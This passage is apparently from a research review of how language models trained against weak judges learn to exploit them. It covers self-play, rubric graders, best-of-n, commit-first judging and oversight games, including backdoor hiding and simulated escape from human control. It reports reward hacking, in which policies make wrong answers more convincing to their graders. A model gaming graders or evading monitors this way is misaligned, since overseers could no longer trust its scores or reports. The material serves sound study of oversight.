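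Debate may stop helping when the judge is too weak. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues its case to the judge. Across tasks in code, logic and mathematics, debate gave better results than consultancy only when the judge was above a capability threshold. They did not train the debaters. The handicapped Flash Lite may still have been above such a threshold, since it kept the full model's knowledge.

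Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, fixed critics did no better than having no critic, or did worse. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, reached a different conclusion in an experiment that replaced training with selection. For each of 28 questions in coding, visual puzzles and formal proofs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker open model scored every pair of solution and critique, so the group could calculate the effect of picking the best of n solutions and the harshest of m critiques.

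Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy on some tasks, including coding, but raised it on the visual puzzles by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critic reduced the loss of accuracy in coding and formal proofs, but picking the harshest of ten critiques was no better than using an ordinary one, within the margin of error. A second round, in which the solver replied, helped in coding and puzzles but hurt in proofs.

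These findings can both be right. Selecting among ten or twenty solutions may not find the ones that exploit a fixed critic, whereas a model can learn to produce them over a long training run. Arcadia Alignment itself suggests that training the critic might start to matter under more optimization pressure.

### A model that grades itself

A policy can exploit a judge that is no weaker than itself. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) used self-play, in which the same model writes the answers and judges them. The main model was Qwen3-4B, and the questions were school-level word problems from GSM8K. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and scored them without a reference answer. Zhou then paired an accepted answer with a rejected one to the same question and used direct preference optimization to train the model to prefer the accepted one. This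 method trains on pairs instead of numerical rewards, but the judge's verdicts still determine which outputs become more likely.

After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of the model's answers to the 1,319 test questions, up from 72%, while true accuracy stayed near 20%. The model's wrong answers had become more convincing. The judge from before training accepted 65% of the original wrong answers and 91% of the later ones. Acceptance did not rise this way in a comparison run that rewarded exact matches with the answer key, so the judge's reward caused the rise, not the training method.

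Zhou deliberately kept accuracy this low by switching off the policy's reasoning and making it answer in a fixed format, so that the judge would have many wrong answers to accept. When the same model solved the problems as an independent check on the answers, it got 93% right. So although the policy and judge were the same model, the judge was potentially a much better solver than the handicapped policy. The experiment shows that being able to solve the problems doesn't protect a judge that doesn't use that ability, but it provides no direct evidence about weak supervisors.

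When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, acceptance rose clearly in only three of five runs, again without any gain in accuracy. It did not rise in the other two.

### How large the gap can get

Zhou derives a limit on how far the judge's acceptance rate can exceed the true accuracy. Let a be the true accuracy, f the false-positive rate, and m the share of correct answers that the judge rejects.

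1. The judge accepts a(1 − m) right answers and (1 − a)f wrong ones, as shares of all answers.
2. Subtracting a from their sum gives the gap: (1 − a)f − am.
3. Since f is at most 1 and am is at least 0, the gap is at most 1 − a.

In the earlier table, with 60% accuracy and a false-positive rate of 90%, the gap is 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30, and the limit is 0.40. In Zhou's main experiment, the gap was 0.735 and the limit, calculated from the starting accuracy, was 0.791.

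The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the policy's accuracy can't exceed the policy's error rate, because a judge can accept at most all of the answers. Exploitation therefore has more room to grow when accuracy is low. When Zhou let the policy reason, it started at 84% accuracy on a harder version of the questions, and the gap after self-play was only 0.09. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, accuracy started at 89%, and acceptance finished slightly below accuracy.

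Using the starting accuracy to set the limit assumes that training doesn't lower accuracy. Accuracy didn't fall in Zhou's experiment, but in the DeepMind runs it fell after its peak, so the room for wrong answers grew as exploitation continued.

### Why more judges did not help

If each judge had its own blind spots, an error that fooled one would probably not fool another. Zhou tested this by giving the wrong answers to other models that had played no part in the training:

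| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy itself | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| First three, all must accept | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from the run with the smallest effect. Across three runs, the three-judge panel accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers after self-play.

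The panel was barely stricter than Llama alone. Zhou attributes this to all the judges responding to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of the wrong answers look plausible, and each judge accepts those with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.1. Each judge then accepts 50% of wrong answers. All three judges would accept about 36% of them, compared with 12.5% if their verdicts were independent, because plausible answers often fool all three. If training makes every wrong answer plausible, the figure rises to 73%.

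Other ways of combining the verdicts have the same weakness, as long as an extra vote to accept can never turn an acceptance into a rejection. Using the panel as the reward didn't solve the problem either. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share that Qwen3-14B accepted, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

### A judge that answers first

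Zhou's successful remedy was to make the judge write down its own answer first, then accept the policy's answer only if the two matched. This gave a false-positive rate of 0.012, which means accepting about one wrong answer in a sample of 128 questions. The rate was 0.719 when the judge was only told to solve the problem itself and to reject when unsure. The judge could see the policy's answer in both cases.

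This is because a wrong answer can now be accepted only if the judge independently makes the same mistake. That can't happen more often than the judge makes any mistake, so the false-positive rate is at most one minus its solving accuracy. For a judge that is right 93% of the time, the limit is 0.07. The measured rate is even lower because two wrong answers often differ. The 0.719 measured without commitment is about ten times the limit, so the answer under review must have influenced the judge even when it was instructed to solve the problem itself.

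Zhou also trained with a stricter version of the reward, in which the judge never sees the policy's answer. Over three runs, this reward accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. But the policy's accuracy stayed flat, and even using the answer key as the reward had raised it by only three points. The experiment shows that the stricter reward resists exploitation, but not that it can make a policy better than its judge.

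The limit is much less reassuring for a weak supervisor. A judge that solves two-thirds of the problems, like DeepMind's, could accept a third of wrong answers, or more if it tends to fail on the same problems as the policy. It would also reject correct answers to every problem it got wrong. Training then rewards agreement with the judge, much as training on fixed labels does. The policy can still surpass a judge whose mistakes are scattered. For example, if the judge gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong ones 20% of the time, the right answer earns the highest average reward. But training favours a wrong answer if it is the one the judge gives most often.

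Zhou found that the effect of having judges commit to their own solutions first depended on their ability. The judges chose the best of 16 programs written by Qwen3-1.7B. Committing first reduced the gap between acceptance and accuracy from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points.

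Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, observed both outcomes with a single judge, Claude Opus 4.8. In each run, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 programs over 12 rounds, and the best two of each round served as models for the next. The score combined the judge's opinion with tests that the search could see, while a hidden set of tests measured whether the programs were right. On two of the four tasks, the programs were correct from the start. The other two gave opposite results:

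| Task | High-scoring but faulty, ordinary judge | High-scoring but faulty, commit-first judge |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 |

In the interval task, the faulty programs joined intervals that did not touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The ordinary judge cited the line responsible as a reason for full marks. In the duration task, the judge's own solution wrongly accepted malformed input. One of the two commit-first runs ended with programs that scored two-thirds on the hidden tests, the same as the judge's solution.

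General capability poorly predicted which judge would resist exploitation. When Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model than Opus, judged the interval task by the ordinary method, only 4 of the run's 96 programs were faulty but scored highly. Haiku also solved that task in all three separate attempts, whereas Opus solved it in one of three. The commit-first method's success with Opus may therefore have been partly luck, and two tasks with two runs each provide little basis for generalizing. Gozel recommends having a judge attempt the tasks beforehand and checking its solutions against hidden tests. This cost only pennies here, but it requires some tasks with known ground truth.

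## Experiments that vary how much the policy is optimized

In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, training against the same judge first made the policy more accurate and then less accurate. This suggests that moderate optimization improves true performance, but further optimization leads the policy to exploit the judge's errors. If so, a developer could use a weak judge safely by stopping training before accuracy starts to fall.

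### How Gao and colleagues measured the curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured true performance at many levels of optimization. Human ratings at every level would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer it scored higher as the better one. Gao and colleagues used 90,000 of the pairs to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

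The smallest proxies had far fewer parameters than the policy, but they learned from a gold model five times the policy's size. The prompts were general instructions without an answer key, so the experiment doesn't show how the proxies and the policy compared in skill.

Gao and colleagues measured pressure by d, the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy. For best-of-n selection, in which the proxy picks the best of n answers, the KL distance depends only on n:

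KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

If the starting policy's average gold score counts as zero, these formulas fit the gold score:

- best-of-n selection: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how much early optimization raises the gold score, and β how quickly further optimization erodes that gain. Both depend on the proxy. As an invented example for best-of-n, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve's slope, α − 2βd, reaches zero at d = α/(2β) = 2, where the gold score is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.

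| Samples n | KL distance | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |

For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.7, where the gold score is 1.36.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β in both kinds of optimization, so the gain eroded more slowly. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance. This is limited evidence that a bigger policy doesn't exploit a given proxy sooner, because Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes.

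However, the same KL distance does not represent the same amount of optimization for every method. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL distance than best-of-n both to reach peak performance and to decline from it, so a distance that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

The gold model is also an imperfect stand-in for the truth. One prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers was the correct one, "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and scored −0.34, as the average curve would suggest. But the best of 30,000 was about a pothole and scored 0.55, more than the sponge.

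*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a curve of the same shape for methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It fitted the reinforcement learning formula to their results, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. The formula fitted well, but a quadratic in d had a similar error, so the data are stronger evidence that quality rises and then falls than that it follows this particular equation.

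### A weak and a strong verifier

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) tracks policies through training on medical and scientific questions. Each question has a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for a good answer. An LLM grader, called the verifier, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria it marks as met. The main policy is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained with GRPO.

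The weak verifier was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models provided the reference judgments. On the starting policy's answers, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The strong verifier agreed on 92% of both. "Weak" here means less accurate than the panel. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether GPT-4o-mini was less capable than the policy, and it may well have been more capable.

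They also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a separate benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. With the weak verifier, the score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of what it had gained. With the strong verifier, the score rose to 0.319 at step 350 and then stayed about level.

To measure exploitation, Mahmoud and colleagues looked every 25 steps at the criteria that the verifier had newly credited, and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected:

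| Run | At the first checkpoint | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, weak verifier | 39% | 65% |
| Science, weak verifier | 63% | 75% |
| Medical, strong verifier | 15–21% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong verifier | 19–28% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern in the medical setting with the weak verifier. They also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although they earned more reward from the panel than the smaller policy did. Each set-up had only one training run.

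Part of the climb may reflect which criteria were left to learn. If the policy first learns the criteria it can easily meet, later credits will more often be for criteria it can't meet. But the falling HealthBench score shows that the policy also got worse at the end.

The initial 39% matters as much as the later increase because moderate optimization produced substantial exploitation while the policy was still improving. Among 53,447 wrongly credited cases, the most common error was crediting a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them. More training produced more errors but hardly changed the mix, which was similar for both verifiers, although the weak one made about seven times as many errors.

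### More samples without training

Best-of-n isolates the effect of pressure because neither the policy nor the grader changes. Suppose a policy solves a problem with probability p, and the grader scores a right answer above a wrong one with probability A, the judge AUC for that problem. With two samples, the chosen answer is right if both are right, or if one is right and the grader prefers it:

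p² + 2p(1 − p)A = p + p(1 − p)(2A − 1)

With p = 0.5 and A = 0.7, the second sample raises accuracy from 50% to 60%. It raises accuracy whenever A is above 0.5 and lowers it whenever A is below 0.5.

With many samples, only the highest scores matter. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse the case where the scores of right and wrong answers each follow a bell curve. If wrong answers score lower on average but vary more, selection helps at first and eventually picks mostly wrong answers. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

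n* = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

If the means differ by 1.5 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, n* is e^4.5, or about 90. Accuracy can also improve steadily, fall before it improves, or fall from the start, depending on which answers have the higher mean and which have the larger standard deviation.

Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs, using reward models with up to 8 billion parameters. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, a combination that produces a rise and fall. The experiment wasn't designed to use weak graders, and Pythia-12B, one of the models that wrote the answers, is much older than the reward models.

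Accuracy rarely fell in another experiment. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each prompt. The top-scoring eighth of the answers was less accurate than average in only six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, and all six involved programming. Accuracy clearly rose and then fell in just one combination, where it peaked at two samples with Eurus-RM-7B and was 5.9 points lower at 32. Gui and colleagues did not select the reward models for being weaker than the policies, and one had 340 billion parameters.

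Thirty-two samples may also be too few to reveal a problem. If the grader's errors affect only the top 0.1% of scores, they can change accuracy by at most 3.2 points at n = 32, because a set of 32 answers will usually contain none that score that high. With several thousand samples, the same errors could determine which answer is chosen in most cases.

When a grader only accepts or rejects answers, a developer can keep sampling until one passes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied this method on programming problems. A benchmark's standard unit tests, rather than a weaker model, served as the supervisor. These tests were incomplete, so a larger set of hidden tests measured whether accepted programs really worked.

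In this setting, more attempts don't reduce accuracy, but they do let more wrong programs pass. In a hypothetical example, half of the problems are easy, with 90% of attempts correct and no false positives. On the other half, 2% of attempts are correct and 8% are wrong but pass. After one attempt per problem, the developer has correct programs for 46% of the problems and faulty ones that passed for 4%. With unlimited attempts, these figures rise to 60% and 40%. The tests are as reliable as before, but the extra attempts go mostly to the hard problems, where most programs that pass are wrong.

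Whether more attempts are worthwhile then depends on how much harm a faulty program does. If the harm is four times the benefit of a correct program, more attempts lower the value per problem in the example from 0.46 − 4 × 0.04 = 0.30 to 0.60 − 4 × 0.40 = −1.00. Stroebl and colleagues found that, at this ratio, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in their main comparison. They also found that weaker models wrote more faulty programs that passed the tests, so some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

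The same problem affects training data that developers collect by repeated sampling. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts and LLM judges rechecked solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted. They found more false positives among solutions to problems that had needed more attempts.

Asking the grader several times is not a reliable remedy. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that taking a majority vote can increase false acceptances. If a grader accepts a certain wrong answer 60% of the time, the majority of three independent verdicts accepts it 65% of the time, and the rate approaches 100% as more votes are added.

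### Runs without a beneficial phase

Moderate optimization pressure helps only if performance rises at first, and sometimes it doesn't. With three of Gui and colleagues' reward models, accuracy on the programming task fell from the first extra sample. It dropped by 16.5 points with Starling-7B, 17.1 with InternLM2-7B and 7.6 with Nemotron-340B. For these models, the best number of samples was one, which means not using the reward model.

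Accuracy can also stay flat during training, as it did in Zhou's self-play experiment and Wang's experiment. Stopping either run earlier would have prevented some exploitation but would not have produced a better policy than the one the developer started with.

Mahmoud and colleagues also had the panel's models compare the original model with the final medical policy from the successful strong-verifier run, this time without a rubric. The judges preferred the original on 78% of prompts. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but they were nearly three times as long, and the judges rated them lower for factual correctness, relevance and conciseness. HealthBench also uses rubrics, so the policy's rising score on it doesn't rule out this kind of decline. The comparison also doesn't show whether an earlier checkpoint would have beaten the original model.

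The amount of optimization therefore doesn't determine the outcome by itself. It determines how far the policy moves along a curve, but the grader's errors and the policy's answers determine whether that curve rises, falls or does both.

### Stopping without true labels

When there is a peak, the verifier's reward doesn't show where it is. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, the verifier's reward was highest at or just before the final checkpoint, even when the panel's reward had peaked much earlier. Burns and colleagues had a similar problem when they used weak labels to decide when to stop training.

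A simple rule is to stop training when the measured reward stops rising noticeably. *Critical-State RL* (2026) tests this rule in a toy model where training increases a parameter θ, the measured reward is 1 − e^(−θ), and the true reward is lower by 0.15θ. The true reward peaks at θ = 1.9, where the slope of the measured reward has fallen to 0.15.

| When training stops | Average step | True reward |
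|---|---|---|
| True reward stops improving | 9.2 | 0.560 |
| Measured reward stops improving | 19.0 | 0.547 |
| Fixed end of training | 60 | 0.449 |

Stopping when the measured reward flattens works almost as well here, but only because it flattens soon after the true reward peaks. That may not happen in a real run, and in the rubric runs this rule would have meant training almost to the end.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no true labels or second grader. At each checkpoint, the policy answers questions with the rubric in its instructions. They then compare the probabilities the policy assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap narrows as the policy learns to answer as if it had seen the criteria. With the weak verifier, the gap stopped narrowing partway through training, and in all four main runs it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak.

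For all three policy sizes, stopping at the smallest gap would have given a panel reward within 0.13% of the best. Stopping at the highest verifier reward would have fallen short by 0.45% to 1.81%, so the choice of stopping rule made little difference by this measure. The method also depends on the policy already being able to meet the criteria when it sees them. The untrained policy could do this, since with the medical rubric in its instructions it received a higher panel reward than any trained checkpoint did without it. The signal isn't available for tasks where nobody can write down what a good answer contains.

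For best-of-n, Yano and colleagues estimate the turning point, n*, from the scores alone. Their rule fits two bell curves to the scores, treats the one with the higher mean as the right answers, and stops sampling once the number of samples exceeds the estimated n*. It considers stopping only after 32 samples, and only if the curve with the lower mean is wider. In tests with a reward model that was especially prone to the problem, the rule improved accuracy on datasets where more sampling eventually lowered it, but not on those where accuracy kept rising. The rule can't detect when a grader gives wrong answers the higher average score, because it would treat those answers as right.

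A developer can also check a separate measure of quality during training. *EvalStop* (2026) does this automatically. In its tests, checking after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computation, while checking after every 30% saved less than 1%. The tests used generated workloads with a preset share of runs that hacked the reward, so they show the value of frequent checks but not how easy it is to find a trustworthy measure.

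### KL penalties and budgets

A KL penalty set before training limits how much the policy is optimized, but it doesn't necessarily make that optimization safer. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL distance, a larger penalty gave a higher proxy score but no measurable improvement in the gold score. The penalty affected the gold score much as stopping early did, so the developer still had to know where to stop. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. Mahmoud and colleagues used a small KL penalty in all their runs, and it did not prevent the policy from exploiting the weak verifier.

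Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a KL budget from the amount of data behind the reward model. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A policy with KL budget K, using M comparisons between answers, can gain at most

σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the chance that an answer in the data is relevant to a new prompt. The data limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of those can be only so much better than average. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), a larger budget can't raise the maximum.

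With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, that point is at K = 13.3. With 30,000 comparisons it is at K = 11.0, so ten times as much data raises the maximum gain by only about 10%. The point also depends on p, which a developer would have to estimate. If p is 0.01, it falls to K = 8.7 for 300,000 comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues report that this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments. Their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and the policy had 4 billion, but a 70-billion-parameter model supplied the labels. The theory allows for random labelling errors but not for a supervisor who consistently prefers a certain kind of wrong answer. It gives the point where the maximum gain stops growing, which may not be where true reward starts to fall.

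### Small audited samples

True labels for a sample of answers would address the problem more directly. Gui and colleagues used half of their labelled data to decide whether to cap the number of samples and the other half to test the cap. Compared with always choosing the best of 32 answers, the cap raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points in the six problematic combinations and 0.85 points across all 65. Ordinary ranking accuracy was about as good at predicting where a cap would help. The audit needed labels for all 32 answers to each prompt, so it was not especially small, and it tested selection rather than training.

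The number of labels a developer needs to detect a decline in accuracy during training depends on the size of the decline. Suppose two checkpoints answer the same n questions, and exactly one of them is right on 10% of the questions. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then about √(0.1/n). For a two-point decline to be twice the standard error, n must be about 1,000. If accuracy falls by 20 points and exactly one checkpoint is right on 25% of the questions, about 20 questions are enough. A small audit can therefore catch a collapse in accuracy but could easily miss a slight decline after a peak. Without an answer key, the developer also has to pay for new judgments at every checkpoint, because the policy's answers keep changing.

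## Experiments that separate the capability gap from the grader's quality

Optimization pressure lets a policy find its grader's errors, but it doesn't explain why some graders are much easier to exploit than others. One possible explanation is the capability gap, or how much more capable the policy is than its grader. Kenton and colleagues take this view, writing that reward hacking worsens "precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". The other is the grader's own quality, since a grader that accepts many wrong answers may be easy to exploit whatever policy trains against it.

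If the capability gap decides the outcome, a grader that works today will stop working as policies improve, and developers will have to improve graders at the same pace. If the grader's quality decides it, one good grader could supervise much stronger policies, as long as it still detects their errors.

### Why changing one model is not enough

Most experiments vary either the judge or the policy, but not both. When Kenton and colleagues handicapped the judge, their policy exploited it sooner, but the handicap both lowered the judge's quality and widened the capability gap, so either could explain the result. Any experiment with a single policy has this problem, because ranking the judges by quality gives the same order as ranking them by their lead over the policy.

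Experiments that keep the judge fixed and vary the policy have produced conflicting results, although the design looks cleaner. In Burns and colleagues' chess experiments with fixed labels, PGR fell as the gap grew, but Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar rise in exploitation across three policy sizes. Gao and colleagues found that the difference between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for their two policy sizes, although they note that this contradicts some of their internal findings. The design also doesn't hold the grader's quality constant, because judges tend to be worse at telling a stronger policy's right answers from its wrong ones.

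In a crossed design, researchers train several policies against several judges and compare combinations in which both models differ. Suppose that, on a hypothetical skill scale, a judge with a score of 50 grades a policy with a score of 20, and a judge with a score of 80 grades a policy with a score of 60. The first judge should resist exploitation longer if the capability gap matters more, because it leads its policy by 30 points rather than 20, but the second should resist longer if the judge's own quality matters more.

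### Twelve combinations on school mathematics

Wang ran an experiment of this kind on the GSM8K word problems. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. After brief training on 2,000 worked solutions, the smaller policy solved 33% of held-out problems and the larger solved 61%. Three Qwen2.5 judges and one Llama judge graded both policies. Three more judges graded only the smaller policy, and another graded only the larger policy, which was bigger than that judge. Each of the 12 combinations of policy and judge had two to four training runs. The judges gave their verdicts without reasoning first, and training used no KL penalty.

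Some judges accepted many more wrong answers than others before training, so Wang measured how much of the remaining room for error the policy had used up:

fooled fraction = (false-positive rate − starting rate) / (1 − starting rate)

If a judge accepts 40% of wrong answers at first and 70% later, the fooled fraction is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. For the Qwen2.5 judges, Wang's estimates translate into roughly these numbers of training steps before the fraction reached 0.5:

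| Judge | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20 | 21 |
| 3B | 26 | 37 |
| 7B | 192 | 90 |

The larger policy fooled the 7B judge sooner than the smaller policy did. With the 3B judge it was, if anything, slower, and with the 1.5B judge there was no clear difference. If the capability gap determined how quickly a policy fools its judge, the larger policy should have been faster with every judge. Even the 7B result depends on the threshold. When Wang lowered it from 0.5 to 0.3, the two policies reached it at about the same time.

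Before the runs with the 3B judge, Wang had chosen two pairs of judge-policy combinations to compare. In one pair, the 3B judge graded the 0.5B policy and the 7B judge graded the 1.5B policy. The 3B judge had the larger lead over its policy, but its policy fooled it 3.5 times sooner (interval 2.4 to 5.1). In the other pair, the judge with the larger lead lasted about half as long. Both results contradict the gap account. The uncertainty is larger than the intervals suggest, because a handful of runs on one task are weak evidence about other tasks.

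Wang also measured the depth of exploitation, defined as the average fooled fraction between steps 101 and 150. For the 0.5B policy, it was approximately:

| Judge family | 1–1.5B | 3B | 7–8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Llama | not tested | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2 | 0.99 | not tested | 0.85 |

Within each family, the policy fooled the larger judge less deeply, although the OLMo-2 difference is barely distinguishable from zero. Across families, size predicts depth poorly, since a 7B OLMo-2 judge did no better than a 3B Llama judge. Over all 12 combinations, depth had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC before training, so judges that discriminated better at the start tended to be fooled less deeply.

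Wang compared the two policies on 324 problems that both had failed in every attempt before training, and the larger policy did not fool any judge more often than the smaller one. The averages above could hide an advantage for the larger policy, because the problems it still gets wrong are harder and errors on them may be easier to miss. Late in training, the fooled fraction was 0.98 for both policies with the 1.5B judge. It was 0.83 for the smaller policy and 0.66 for the larger with the 3B judge, and 0.37 and 0.34 with the 7B judge.

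Most of the accepted errors were ordinary mistakes. In 127 of the 220 accepted answers that Wang examined, the first error was a wrong plan for solving the problem, such as one that missed a step. In another 54, it was an arithmetic mistake, and these were no more common with the weaker Qwen judges than with the 7B one.

### What the policies learned

None of the 12 combinations raised average held-out accuracy by more than 4 points. When Wang used the answer key as the reward instead, the 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points, so the judges' rewards seem to have limited its improvement. The 0.5B policy gained only 2.2 points with the answer key, too little to distinguish from zero, so its flat accuracy cannot be attributed to the judges. Even the larger policy's gain from the answer key was small, so the experiment could show little weak-to-strong generalization.

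These accuracies come from greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most likely next token. Accuracy on randomly sampled answers rose much more in some combinations. With the 3B judge, it rose in the first 50 steps by 13 points for the smaller policy and 23 for the larger. But most of the gain came on problems that the policy already solved under greedy decoding. Training had made the policy give answers it already favoured more consistently, and the answer-key reward had a similar effect early in training. A developer who tracked only sampled accuracy could mistake this gain for new mathematical skill.

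### Why the two accounts remain tangled

Wang defines the gap as the judge's AUC minus the policy's accuracy, after converting both to log-odds. For the 1.5B judge, the gap is about 1.75 with the smaller policy and 0.29 with the larger one, yet both policies fooled the judge at almost the same step. Because the gap is calculated from AUC, it is correlated with the judge's quality by construction, and only differences between the two policies can separate the two. The gap's correlation with depth was about −0.3, weaker than AUC's −0.69, but the interval for the difference reaches zero. Neither the gap nor AUC had a correlation with the speed of exploitation that was clearly different from zero.

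Nearly all the judges were also at least as large as the policy, but the gap account is mainly about weaker judges. Even the one smaller judge, Qwen3-0.6B, was about as good at the task as the 1.5B policy it graded. The policy fooled the smaller judge no sooner than the 1.5B judge, and to about the same depth. But that depth was 0.965 for the 1.5B judge, so even a much weaker judge could hardly have done worse by this measure. Greedy accuracy on a set of 100 problems did fall in these runs, from 61% to 47.5%, after a small initial rise.

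Wang first planned to use a smaller judge from the policy's own family, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Its AUC was 0.581, below Wang's preset minimum of 0.60, so Wang never used it in training. The minimum is a sensible way to avoid judges that barely do better than guessing, but it also excluded the most clearly weaker judge available.

AUC is not yet a dependable way to choose a judge either. Wang searched eight combinations for a better predictor and chose how quickly an answer's chance of being correct rises with the judge's score. In that search, this predictor had a correlation of 0.95 with depth, against 0.76 for AUC. AUC then ranked three new judges correctly and the new predictor did not, but a random ordering would be correct one time in six. Wang also cites Huang and colleagues (2026), who found that policies still exploited more accurate mathematics verifiers, especially fine-tuned ones.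 The link between AUC and depth may therefore hold only for judges without special training.

### Oversight as a contest of skill

The gap account has its most explicit mathematical form in work that involves no training. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch bad behaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it. Each model receives one Elo rating for each role. Elo is the rating system used in chess, and it gives the Guard's chance of winning as

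1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%, and a Houdini 400 points ahead leaves the Guard with about 9%.

These ratings measure skill at a particular game, so Engels and colleagues relate them to general ability, for which they use ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' replies. They propose a curve with three parts. Skill at the game stays flat while a model is too weak to play, rises in a straight line once it can, and flattens again when it plays as well as possible. Models playing a simple counting game showed all three parts. The researchers then fitted curves for four oversight games:

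| Game | Houdini's task | Guard's task | How skill rises with general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hide among five villagers and eliminate them | Identify the hidden player | Faster for the Guard |
| Debate | Argue for an assigned answer | Judge which answer is right | Only for the Guard |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a malicious flaw in a program | Detect it | Faster for Houdini |
| Wargames | Break out of human control in a simulation | Contain it | Faster for the Guard |

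On the straight part of the curves, let a be a role's starting level, m its slope and g a model's general rating. Houdini's lead at the game is then

(a_H − a_G) + m_H × (g_H − g_G) + (m_H − m_G) × g_G

The middle term, the capability gap, determines the outcome alone only if the slopes are equal. Otherwise, the last term makes the Guard's own level matter too. In Debate, one of the model's four games, Houdini's slope is close to zero, so the gap cancels out and only the judge's ability counts. This result matches the quality account, even though the model is built around the gap. In Backdoor Code, stronger models produced more working backdoors, but those that worked were no harder to detect, so the stronger models' advantage came from better programming rather than better concealment.

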